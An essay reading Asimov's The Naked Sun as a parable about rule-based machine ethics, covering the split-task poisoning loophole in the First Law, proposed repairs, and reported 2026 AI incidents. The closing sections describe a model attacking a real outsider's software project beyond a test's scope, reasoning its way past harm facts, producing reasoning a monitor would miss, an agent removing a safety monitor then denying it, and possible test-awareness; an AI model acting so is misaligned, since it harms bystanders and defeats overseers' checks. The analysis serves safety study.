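# Asimov's The Naked Sun and the loopholes of the Three Laws

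## The novel, its robot-dependent world and the Three Laws

Isaac Asimov's *The Naked Sun* (1957) is a science-fiction murder mystery set on Solaria, a planet where robots outnumber people ten thousand to one. Every robot there obeys the Three Laws of Robotics, fictional safety rules, the highest of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Someone still uses robots to commit murder. Writers on rule-based machine ethics, the attempt to make machines behave well by giving them explicit rules, have read the story as a parable.

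*The Naked Sun* is the second of Asimov's robot novels. Horace Gold, who edited the magazine *Galaxy*, suggested the first, *The Caves of Steel*, in 1952, when he proposed a murder mystery set in a world of robots, with a robot as the detective's partner. Gold ran it as a serial in late 1953, and Doubleday published the book in 1954. Asimov wanted it to be a fair mystery. John Campbell, who edited the rival magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, used to say that detective stories and science fiction could not mix, because an author could always invent a gadget to get the detective out of trouble. The Three Laws partly answer that complaint, since the reader knows from the start what a robot cannot do and the solution has to respect those limits. Asimov began the sequel in October 1955 and offered it to Campbell, who serialised it in *Astounding* from October to December 1956. Doubleday published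 the book in January 1957.

Milicia (2019), in *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun by Isaac Asimov*, puts the action at about the year 5000. By then emigrants from Earth have long since settled fifty other planets, the Outer Worlds. Their descendants, the Spacers, live long and comfortable lives among their robots, while eight billion people on Earth crowd into enclosed underground Cities and dread the open air. Elijah Baley, the detective, is a New York policeman of forty-three who has that dread badly. His partner, R. Daneel Olivaw, is a robot from Aurora, the strongest of the Outer Worlds, and looks so human that the Solarians take him for a man. (The R. stands for Robot.)

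### The Three Laws

Asimov gives the laws in chapter 2, in order of priority:

1. The First Law: a robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. The Second Law: a robot "must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. The Third Law: a robot "must protect its own existence", provided that this conflicts with neither of the other two.

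The ranking matters when two laws conflict, as they do in a scene in the same chapter. Baley is riding in a closed car and orders Daneel to have the roof lowered. Daneel refuses because he expects the sight of open space to harm Baley, and the First Law outranks the Second. Baley thinks of threatening him with a blaster but sees that it would be useless. Self-preservation ranks last, so Daneel would accept destruction rather than let a human come to harm.

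Baley gets his way by tricking Daneel into asking the driver, another robot behind a partition, a harmless question. When the line opens, Baley shouts the order himself. The driver, which presumably knows nothing about Baley's fears, lowers the roof. Daneel moves to countermand the order, but Baley keeps his hand on the switch and warns that Daneel will have to break his fingers to move it. Daneel now risks harming Baley whether he acts or not, and he hesitates long enough for Baley to succeed.

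That hesitation comes from how the laws work inside the positronic brain, the fictional robot brain into which manufacturers build them. Asimov describes a spongy mass of platinum and iridium, in which a thought is a brief current running along paths the manufacturer designed. When two laws or two possible harms conflict, each sets up a potential, something like a voltage, and the higher one determines what the robot does. Daneel weighs harms this way when Baley later lies to a Solarian official. He backs Baley up because he judges that exposing the lie would hurt Baley more than the lie hurts the official.

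Because of the First Law, witnessing harm to a human damages a robot's positronic brain, with the severity depending on the circumstances. After one attack in the novel, the robot that had served the victim drags a leg and lisps, and even Daneel reports something like shock. Solarians don't use robots as surgeons, because cutting human flesh would probably leave a robot in need of major repairs. They have trouble using robots to discipline children for the same reason. Klorissa Cantoro, who works at the planet's only nursery, has watched a three-year-old bring a dozen robots to a standstill by falsely shouting that they were hurting him. Only a very advanced robot would suspect that the child was lying.

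Asimov explained where the laws came from in his 1983 introduction to the novel. The word "robot" entered the language through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, in which artificial workers rebel and destroy the human species. *Frankenstein* had already told a similar story on a smaller scale. In the 1920s and 1930s, robots in fiction regularly destroyed their creators, and the usual moral was that people should leave some knowledge alone. Asimov disliked this moral even as a boy. He argued that fire and speech are dangerous too, and that people learned to handle both. He saw a robot as an engineering device, and engineers build safeguards into their devices. He and Campbell put those safeguards into words on 23 December 1940, while discussing a story about a mind-reading robot. All three laws first appeared in print in his story "Runaround", published in the March 1942 issue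 of *Astounding*.

The laws were thus a response to one particular fear, that robots would rebel. Nobody on Solaria still has that fear, and Asimov's mystery depends on their confidence in robots.

### Solaria

Soon after they land, Daneel tells Baley that Solaria has 20,000 people, thirty million square miles of usable land, and about 200 million working robots, or 10,000 per person. Aurora has the next highest ratio of the Outer Worlds, at fifty to one. The Solarians keep their population at 20,000 by controlling births and immigration, and meet any new need by making more robots. They also export specialised robots to the other worlds, which helped them win and keep their independence.

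Anselmo Quemot, the planet's only sociologist, tells Baley how this came about. About three hundred years earlier, rich families from the neighbouring planet Nexon began to build summer homes on Solaria. Crowding on Nexon had led to limits on how many robots a household could own, but on Solaria the families had an empty planet and unlimited labour, so their estates could be as large as they liked. Quemot's estate covers 950 square miles, and ten thousand is not unusual. The size of an estate determines its owner's social standing, and part of the pleasure of a large one is never running into a neighbour. People who did not want to meet developed better equipment for projecting their images to one another, which gave them even less reason to meet, a process Quemot calls a kind of feedback.

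Solarians distinguish between "viewing" and "seeing". Viewing means meeting by projected image, which on Solaria is so lifelike that Baley talks to an official for some time before he realises the man is not in the room. Seeing means meeting in person, which most Solarians find disgusting. Gladia Delmarre, whom Baley questions, steps out of her shower undressed in front of him without embarrassment because he is only viewing her. Quemot agrees to see Baley, partly as an experiment. He turns his chair to the wall, imagines that he can smell his visitor, and runs from the room when Baley uses the phrase "face to face". A few minutes later he is chatting comfortably with Baley by image from another part of the house.

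Solarians train their children to live apart. Small children at the nursery insist on playing together, but the staff isolate them for a period each day and lengthen it every year. By age ten, a child can go a week without any contact except viewing. Husbands and wives live in separate quarters and meet in person on scheduled days.

Solaria has no police, because it has had no violent crime for two centuries. It has perhaps ten doctors. The one who matters to the plot has practised for more than two hundred years, can't recall another case of poisoning, and doesn't know how to test for poison.

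The planet works like the locked room of a murder mystery. Hardly anyone can bear to come within arm's reach of another person, so when a man dies of a blow to the head, there are very few suspects. Robots do the chores in every room of every house, and people notice them no more than the furniture. Baley asks Gladia whether anyone else was present when she found her husband's body, and she says no, although a robot was standing there. Daneel points out that a robot isn't "anybody else", and Baley admits that in her place he would hardly have mentioned a table. Even someone who did think of the robots would dismiss them as suspects because of the First Law.

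### The case

The dead man is Rikaine Delmarre, a fetal engineer who ran the nursery where all Solarian children grow up from a month after conception. Gladia, an artist, had been his wife for ten years, and the authorities had arranged their marriage by gene analysis. Hannis Gruer, the head of Solarian security, asked for Baley because he suspected a conspiracy and thought someone from a crowded planet would understand hostile people better than Solarians do. Jothan Leebig, a brilliant and reclusive roboticist, had been developing experimental robots with Delmarre. Baley eventually identifies Leebig as the man behind the crimes.

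Delmarre came to his wife Gladia's quarters on their scheduled day, talked with her for a few minutes and went to a laboratory he kept there. About a quarter of an hour later, she heard him shout. By her account, she ran to him, found his skull crushed and summoned the robots before she fainted. Gruer reasons that only Gladia could have killed him, because Delmarre would have let no one else near him. But she apparently could not have done it, because there is no weapon and she had little time to hide one. The robots arrived within about six minutes of the shout, and the household's waste disposer had destroyed nothing sizeable for a day.

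The other evidence is poor, largely because of the robots. They had washed the body and prepared it for cremation before the doctor could examine it properly. The strange robot at the scene belonged to nobody's regular staff, and its brain was so badly damaged that it could only repeat "You're going to kill me". The Solarians scrapped it as a total loss.

Baley, Gruer and Daneel discuss this robot in chapter 6. Daneel says that it cannot have been in the room when the victim was struck, because it would have prevented the murder. Gruer agrees at once, citing the First Law. Baley also accepts the point, and supposes that the robot came in from next door too late to help. At this stage all three treat the law as firm evidence of what happened, and none of them questions it.

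Then Gruer drinks poisoned water during a viewed conversation with Baley and collapses. His robots search the house and grounds and find no trace of a visitor, and Gladia is at home more than a thousand miles away. Daneel concludes that nobody could have poisoned him. Baley, who has started to think about the robots, replies that this makes the matter clearer, but keeps his explanation to himself.

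The third attack is on Baley. A boy at the nursery shoots an arrow at him, and it misses only because Klorissa shouts and Baley panics and falls. He notices that the tip looks oily and decides that someone has poisoned it. Klorissa is horrified, then relieved, because a robot had been carrying the boy's arrows and had handed him that one. She says no robot would have allowed poison near a human being, so the arrow can't be poisoned. She is using the First Law to dismiss physical evidence that she could test.

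Baley answers by wondering aloud what the First Law is. He has known the wording all his life, as she has, but he has begun to suspect that the usual version leaves something out. In each of the three attacks, a robot was close to the victim or handled what might have killed him, and each time the people around Baley took the law as a reason to look elsewhere for the culprit.

Baley has a second job on Solaria besides investigating the murder. Before he left Earth, an undersecretary named Albert Minnim told him that government sociologists expected the Spacers to wipe out Earth's population within a century. Minnim listed the Spacers' known strengths as their robots, low numbers and long lives, and he wanted Baley to find out whether they had any weaknesses.

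Quemot believes that the number of robots per person rises in every society that accepts them, and that past some critical point the human population begins to fall. He therefore expects all the other worlds to turn into Solarias, with a leisured few at the top and machines in place of the poor. He sees this as the fulfilment of human history. Baley reminds him that a man has been killed on Solaria and that another may yet die.

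In the last chapter Baley, back on Earth, reports that the Spacers' weaknesses are their robots, small population and long lives, the same three things Minnim had listed as strengths. People who live so far apart, with machines to do everything for them, have stopped cooperating and are losing the urge to explore that made them Spacers. Baley expects Earth's people to recover that urge once they can bring themselves to leave their Cities.

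## Why the rule fails and what might repair it

The First Law forbids harm to a human being, but a robot deciding whether to obey an order can't observe an outcome that hasn't happened yet. It has to rely on what it expects the action to do, so in practice the law forbids expected harm. Baley makes this explicit by adding two qualifications. In his version, a robot may do nothing that "to its knowledge" will harm a human being, and may not "knowingly" allow one to come to harm through inaction.

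The rule can be written as a formula:

Refuse action *a* if P(harm | *a*, *K*) > *t*

P(harm | *a*, *K*) is the probability that someone comes to harm if the robot does *a*, given *K*, which is everything this particular robot knows. The threshold *t* is the highest risk the robot will accept. A companion rule would cover inaction by requiring the robot to step in if P(harm | doing nothing, *K*) exceeds *t*. In the positronic brain, *t* is roughly the point at which the First Law potential overtakes the potential the order sets up, so *t* would presumably depend on how forcefully the human gives the order. The formula treats a bruise and a death alike. A sensible designer would distinguish them, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

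The threshold of acceptable risk can't be zero. Roger Clarke (1993) points out in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that robots in the stories often cannot act without some risk to a human, so a useful robot has to judge how much risk is tolerable. In Asimov's first robot story, for example, the robot Robbie knocks the breath out of a little girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor.

### The poisoned milk

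Baley uses an example to show how robots that obey the First Law could still poison someone. It is a split task, a harmful job divided into parts that each look harmless. A murderer tells one robot to stir a liquid into a glass of milk, saying the milk will be thrown away, and then tells a second robot to serve the milk. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Let the threshold *t* be 1 in 100. Suppose the first robot recognises the liquid as a deadly poison but believes what the murderer said about the milk, and so puts the chance that anyone drinks it at 1 in 1,000. That is a tenth of the threshold, so the robot obeys. The second robot knows that a person is about to drink the milk but has no reason to suspect poison, so it puts the chance that the milk is poisoned at 1 in 1,000,000 and also obeys.

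The robots' combined knowledge makes harm nearly certain, because there is poison in the glass and someone is about to drink from it. But neither robot has both facts, so neither has a *K* that raises the probability of harm above *t*. Each robot's estimate is reasonable given what it knows, so better arithmetic would not save the victim.

The obvious response is to lower *t* until one of them refuses.

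| Threshold *t* | First robot | Second robot | Ordinary orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | obeys | obeys | only plainly dangerous ones |
| 1 in 2,000 | refuses | obeys | mixing weedkiller in a bucket, carrying a boiling pan past a child |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | refuses | refuses | serving any food or drink |

With the threshold at 1 in 2,000, the victim lives, but the first robot also refuses every other order with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hurting someone, which probably includes a good deal of housework. The second robot refuses only if the threshold is below one in a million. It would then stop serving milk altogether, because it has the same faint doubt about every glass.

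One in a million is also a high estimate of the chance of poisoning. If each of Solaria's 20,000 people takes five things a day to eat or drink from a robot, that makes about 7.3 billion servings in 200 years. The doctor in the novel can't recall another poisoning in that time. If the doctor's memory is any guide, a robot that learned from experience would put the chance below one in a billion, and the threshold *t* would have to be lower still. The murderer can respond to each cut in *t* by dividing the job into more and smaller parts.

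Asimov had already written about robots that were too cautious. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), as Clarke retells it, people have to work through short and fairly harmless exposures to gamma radiation, and the robots keep "rescuing" them. Officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks the inaction clause, which stops the rescues but creates a new loophole. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch it in time, and then be free to let it fall. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer, in the *Science* editorial *Robot Ethics*, recalls a bleaker example from the same year, Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", in which robots ordered to serve, obey and "guard men from harm" create a totalitarian society.

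If the robots knew everything, the milk murder would fail. An early attempt to program the First Law shows why. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives software agents constraints of the form dont-disturb(*C*), where *C* is a condition worth protecting. A plan satisfies the constraint if *C* still holds after every step wherever it held at the start. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is told to free up disk space. If its planner considers deleting a file that has no backup, the agent has to archive the file first, find another way, or refuse.

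Now let *C* be "this person is alive". The first robot passes the test, because stirring poison into milk kills nobody. The second robot, if it knows what is in the glass, finds that serving the milk would make *C* false, and refuses. But Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information and that nothing else is changing the world. The milk case breaks both assumptions, since the second robot doesn't know about the poison and the first robot put it there. Weld and Etzioni called how to weaken these assumptions their most important open question. They also expected trouble with the inaction clause, because an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

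### Clarke's extra laws

Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, published his article in two parts, in the December 1993 and January 1994 issues of *IEEE Computer*. He treats Asimov's fiction as a thought experiment in design and asks whether any set of rules could reliably control partly autonomous machines in the real world. He cites *The Naked Sun* for the reworded law and for the household robots that tidy away the evidence of a murder because nobody thought to order them to preserve it.

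Clarke uses the milk case to show that a system of individually safe robots can still be unsafe, because their combined actions can kill people even if none of the robots could knowingly harm them. Even when no one intends harm, a robot that knows no first aid could break an injured person's spine by lifting them. Clarke concludes that designers must treat the laws as part of a system that includes the senses, data and reasoning needed to apply them.

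Clarke then tries to write down the rules that Asimov's robots seem to follow but that Asimov never listed. The Meta-Law forbids a robot to do anything unless the laws are governing its behaviour, so a robot whose safeguards had failed would have to shut itself down. The Procreation Law bars a robot from helping to design or build any robot that is not subject to the laws, which matters once robots manufacture robots. A Law Four requires robots to carry out the duties they are programmed for, so their owners don't have to repeat every order. Further clauses require robots to obey and protect other robots placed above them. Clarke also keeps the Zeroth Law, which Asimov added in 1985 and which puts the safety of humanity above that of any individual.

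None of this would save the man with the milk. Both robots are subject to the laws, presumably came from a law-abiding factory, and are doing their duties. An overseer robot that handed out both jobs might notice the connection, but the murderer can give the orders directly to each robot. The Zeroth Law makes the knowledge problem worse, because a robot has to estimate harm to everybody. One of Asimov's robots complains that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties while the Zeroth deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke replies that harm to individuals was always a matter of probability too, and that Asimov was pretending otherwise for the moment.

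Clarke thinks that even the extended set would not always produce the right behaviour, and that its added complexity would aggravate the old problems and create new ones. It also lacks the simplicity that made the original laws attractive. He concludes more broadly that Asimov's stories show it is impossible to constrain robots reliably by devising and applying a set of rules. The milk case supports this conclusion for rules that each robot applies alone, from its own knowledge. It provides less evidence about the effect of changing what the robots know, or what happens to the people who give the orders.

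### Five repairs

More capable robots would fall for fewer tricks. Klorissa says a very advanced robot might suspect a child of lying. A robot that could smell the poison would raise its estimate of the risk from one in a million to near certainty. But even an intelligent robot can't use a fact that never reaches it, and a murderer who knows robots as well as Leebig does can pick a poison they don't detect. A robot with more judgement would also overrule its owner more often. Clarke notes that in the later novels a telepathic robot manipulates people to solve problems, and would be permitted to make them forget that it could read their minds.

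A murderer could also order the first robot to forget what it has done, so another possible repair is for robots to refuse such orders. A robot that remembers the poison could later learn that someone is about to drink the milk, and the inaction clause would then oblige it to intervene. It would also be a witness. But Solarians would lose some privacy, since they live with robots in every room and presumably have many innocent reasons for wanting them to forget things. A murderer could also silence a robot in other ways, such as with an order Clarke discusses, to do nothing until it hears its name. Asimov seems not to have settled whether the laws still operate during the wait. If they don't, Clarke argues, an attacker could disable a robot guard with a single sentence.

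Asking the purpose of an order sounds more promising, and roboticists were working on something close to it in the 2010s. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* (Scientific American, 2017) describes experiments in which Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz gave a 23-inch humanoid robot a checklist to run before obeying. The robot checked whether it knew how to do the task, whether it was able to do it in general and at that moment, whether its relationship to the speaker obliged it to obey, and whether obeying would break a norm, including one against needless damage to itself. When a person ordered it to walk off a table, the robot refused because its sonar detected no support ahead. After the person promised to catch it, the robot walked off the edge and into the person's arms.

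The promise was true, but the robot could not check it, and Briggs and Scheutz acknowledged that a malicious person could have tricked the robot into a damaging fall. They also imagined a disgruntled employee tricking a factory robot into causing havoc and making it look like a malfunction. A stated purpose is one more piece of information in *K*, and the person giving the order controls it. In the milk case, the murderer has already stated a purpose, which is why the first robot's estimate is so low.

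In their other experiment, people ordered a robot to knock down towers of cans, including one the robot said it had built. When the robot protested, 12 of 23 people left that tower standing. When it didn't protest, everyone had it knock the tower down. So a robot's objections can change people's minds when little is at stake, but they seem unlikely to deter a committed poisoner.

Pooling knowledge directly addresses the gap between what the two robots know. Solarian robots already have the equipment, since they can call one another by radio. If the first robot reports poison in the glass and the second checks before serving, the second robot's estimate rises to nearly 1 and it refuses. Two hundred million robots form about 20 quadrillion pairs, so they would need some shared record instead of asking each other one by one. False alarms look tolerable. If the record wrongly blocked one serving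 in 10,000, it would stop about ten of the 100,000 servings a day assumed above, whereas a threshold low enough to stop the second robot without the record would stop all of them.

The harder problems are about what goes into the record and who controls it. The record contains only what some robot knows, so if the murderer passes the poison off as harmless or stirs it in by hand, the poisoning may never be recorded. The murderer might also order the first robot to keep quiet, and a robot that sees no danger has no First Law reason to disobey. Anyone who could read the record could watch the whole planet, and anyone who could alter it could mislead every robot at once. Clarke recalls a 1961 story, "The Machine That Won the War", in which several managers each secretly adjust a war computer's processing, and the director ends up relying on his own judgement. He argues more generally that long-lived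 systems need checks and balances, with no single authority at the top.

Holding the human liable does not change the robots. An article in The Conversation observes that Asimov's laws apply only to robots, so a human cannot break them, and the person who arranges the poisoning has to be held liable under some other law. Clarke wants legislators to settle in advance who is responsible for harm, so that everyone involved takes due care. Assigning responsibility is fairly easy in most of Asimov's robot stories, where the manufacturer still owns the robots that people use, but Clarke found real legal systems full of gaps, costs and delays.

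Liability deters people who expect to be found out, but Solaria has no police. Its robots clean up murder scenes, and a robot that has forgotten its part can't testify. The repairs help one another here. If a robot refuses to forget, an investigator could identify who gave the order, and a shared record would let the investigator connect two orders that look unrelated. Neither repair guarantees that the victim survives, so the realistic aim is probably to make a murderer tell more lies and leave more traces.

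### The novel in machine ethics

The encyclopedia entry *Machine ethics* traces the term to a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop in *AI Magazine*, which called for a theory and practice of the subject "in the spirit of Asimov's three laws of robotics". *The Naked Sun* has a much smaller place in the literature than the laws themselves. Clarke uses the novel directly, but most of the other sources discuss the Three Laws in general or argue from a different story.

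Weld and Etzioni cite only one work by Asimov, "Runaround". The Conversation's article also starts from that story, in which a robot circles a pool of selenium because its order to fetch the selenium and its need to avoid a toxic gas cancel out. The article's main objection to the laws concerns autonomy. An elderly person may reasonably prefer the risk of a fall to constant monitoring, and a care robot that respected this choice would violate the First Law.

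Susan Leigh Anderson (2007), in *Asimov's “three laws of robotics” and machine metaethics*, draws on "The Bicentennial Man", Asimov's story of a robot that wants to be human. She finds the laws an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whatever moral status robots turn out to have, and suggests starting with programs that advise people on ethical questions. Her references do not include *The Naked Sun*. Anderson (2011) returned to the story in a book chapter to answer people who suppose that Asimov had already provided an ideal set of rules.

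Different stories show different faults in the Three Laws. "Runaround" is about a conflict between two laws, which a designer could address by adjusting their relative strength. Anderson's concerns include how people may treat robots. In the milk case, no laws conflict and nobody mistreats a robot. Both robots work as their makers intended, so a critique based on the other stories can be right about the Three Laws and still leave out the problem Baley noticed.

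### Plots and engineering

One defence of the laws is that Asimov designed them to go wrong because he needed stories. Clarke quotes him as saying that the laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts he required, and that he always seemed to find a new angle in their 61 words. Clarke himself calls them primarily a literary device and concedes that analysing them may seem unfair to Asimov. Sawyer remarks that most of the stories are about things going awry. Using them to estimate how often the First Law fails is like using detective novels to estimate the murder rate. Solaria had two centuries without violent crime before Delmarre's death, but those years offered little material for a novel.

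This defence works well against Clarke's broadest conclusion. Some of the failures he collects depend on details that Asimov invented, such as potentials that balance exactly or robots that read minds. A long list of such failures is weak evidence that no set of rules could ever control a real machine.

The milk case exposes a weakness in the First Law even though it comes from a novel. The Solarians believe that no one can use a robot to kill, and one workable method is enough to refute them. The method needs only robots with limited information and a person willing to lie to them, and both exist outside fiction. But because Asimov made up his three attacks, the novel can't show how often people would attempt such things or how often they would succeed. An engineer would need to know both to decide how much to spend on a shared record or how low to set *t*.

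## How far the parable fits present AI systems

Engineers build present AI systems quite differently from Asimov's robots. A positronic brain has the Three Laws in its structure, so a robot could not knowingly kill someone. A language model has no laws built in this way. Its developer trains it to predict text, then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers until it usually behaves as the developer wants. Written principles can guide the further training. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) describes one such method, constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises answers against a list of principles, and the results replace human ratings. Training produces tendencies that may be strong in one situation and weak in another.

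### Firm rules and judgement

OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec now has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protecting.

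In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the red lines and the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. Users can't override the top level of rules, but they can explicitly override user-level principles, and context can override weaker guidelines. The revision moved the duty to control and report side effects down to a user-level principle.

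The ranking looks a little like Asimov's, since some protections for people come before obedience, but the treatment of a person's own choices is very different. In the Spec, OpenAI says it wants its model to point out consequences that a user may have overlooked, such as regret over an angry email, but not to treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as the user's decision. Daneel refused to lower the car roof for Baley, whereas a robot trained on that principle would presumably have warned him about the open sky and then lowered the roof.

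Baley's qualification of the First Law also has a counterpart in OpenAI's Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes harm minimisation as respecting firm boundaries and accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of what the model does. A consequence is foreseeable only to someone with the relevant facts, so OpenAI's wording includes roughly what Baley found missing from the First Law.

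Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as a document that emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened the contrast. Relying on character leaves more to the model's judgement, so that approach is further from the Three Laws than relying on rules.

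Both documents set out a developer's aims. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, an admission that would put any manufacturer in the novel out of business. Constantin notes that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

A looser comparison with Asimov still works. Training a model on human ratings, like giving a robot Asimov's laws, instils general preferences before anyone knows what situations it will meet. The robots in his 1950 collection *I, Robot* behave strangely, rather than rebel, in cases their designers hadn't foreseen. Chatbots do this too. The delivery company DPD had to shut down features of its customer-service bot after users got it to swear and write a poem calling DPD useless. On this view, it is hard to make AI behave because programming humanlike behaviour is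 easier than programming humanlike ethics. That seems right but incomplete, because it is a lesson from *I, Robot*, and the two robots in Baley's milk example aren't behaving strangely.

### Where the parable fits

The milk case applies most directly to present AI systems, because a person can divide a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. A model that judges each request alone can miss the harm, as Baley's two robots do.

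Developers can respond by having the model take more into account. The revised Spec's subsection on considering context carefully covers how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This enlarges *K*, the threshold rule's term for what the machine knows. But OpenAI presents the guidance mainly as a way to serve users' intentions and preferences, and a better understanding of what an honest user wants doesn't by itself protect against a dishonest one.

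Two other changes that Mowshowitz lists are closer to the novel. OpenAI now counts manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk, and on Solaria the murderer works through other people's robots. OpenAI also tells GPT not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. Asimov had little need for such a rule because Solarian robots take their orders from humans. Current models delegate work to other agents, so a model can be in the murderer's position as well as the robot's.

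The knowledge problem also arises without a murderer, because a robot can see everything in a scene and still not know which action prevents harm. In a March 2026 Deseret News essay on the Three Laws, the bioethicist Wendell Wallach wonders how a robot following the First Law could tell whether someone holding a knife over a fallen soldier is a combatant, a bystander or a medic.

### What models answer when asked

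Baley's rewording assumes that only ignorance keeps the robot from refusing, so it will refuse once it has the missing fact. Sermanet and colleagues tested something close to part of this assumption, whether a model that has the facts will pick the right action.

Sermanet and colleagues asked a language model to list works of science fiction in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. For each work, the model listed the moments of decision, described what the machine did, and made up better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers from 824 works, 95 of them scientific books. Some details are wrong because the researchers relied on the model's recall instead of processing the works themselves. In the question based on *The Terminator*, the defence network Skynet is about to launch its missiles to preserve life on the planet, but in the film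 it sees humans as a threat to itself. The researchers argue that such errors don't matter much, since an invented dilemma can be as hard as the original.

People then marked which answers they would want a machine to choose, for an evaluation set of 51 questions and 264 answers. The fictional machines' decisions matched these choices 21.2% of the time. A present-day model matched them 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when its prompt included a constitution, a list of rules that a language model had derived from other stories in the collection. Constitutions also helped when the researchers added prompts designed to push the model towards bad answers. The paper gives two pairs of figures for this improvement, from 23.3% to 92.3% and from 51.3% to 91.9%.

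The 21.2% figure is a poor basis for comparison, for the same reason that Asimov's plots are a poor guide to failure rates. The gain from the constitution is more interesting because it suggests that written rules improve a model's answers. But the evaluation set includes only answers on which people agreed, which probably excludes the hardest cases. Sermanet and colleagues warn that their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

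The format also leaves out Baley's problem. A question has to describe the situation, and a full description of the milk case would reveal the poison, so almost any model would refuse to serve the glass. In addition, the benchmark records which answer a model endorses when given a dilemma, which may differ from what the model does during a long job.

### A machine that has the facts and goes on

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately runs such tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took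 actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported in October that the incident caused no real-world harm but was still serious.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise, so it may have done harm because it lacked a fact, as in the milk case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by supplying the missing fact. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications saying that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and the model was on the real internet. They then let the model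 continue, with simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed, and separately asked it about the situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not described the attack as harmful and outside its task, but its behavior did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 replays.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 attacked anyway in 3 of 25 replays. The ban stopped it in the other 22, whereas 16 facts about the victim had never stopped it. Asimov ranked avoiding harm above obedience, and for this model in this situation the order seems to be reversed. Three failures in 25 are still a lot for an explicit ban, although an operator would normally put such a limit in the initial instructions, where it might have more effect.

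It is harder to say whether the model "knew" than it would be for a robot. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues replayed, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked included explicit reasoning about harm. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the situation was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible organiser would never let a test involve attacking a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the test. Klorissa likewise puts a belief about the rules ahead of evidence about the world when she decides that the arrow can't be poisoned.

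Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. In terms of the threshold rule, all the facts were in *K*, but the model's estimate of harm stayed low because a low estimate let it finish the job. The researchers suspect that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete a task, though they describe their evidence as relatively indirect. This would be like a manufacturer strengthening the potential behind the Second Law without noticing the effect on the First.

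The bad reasoning also undermines keeping a record that someone can check afterwards, which looked like a promising repair for the milk case. In one incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the written reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

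Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
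| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different implications. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attempt it.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, and this may be real progress. But they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that somebody was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell whether the improvement comes from better values or better recognition of tests. Baley doesn't face this problem, because nobody in the novel suspects that a robot behaves well only when it thinks a roboticist is watching.

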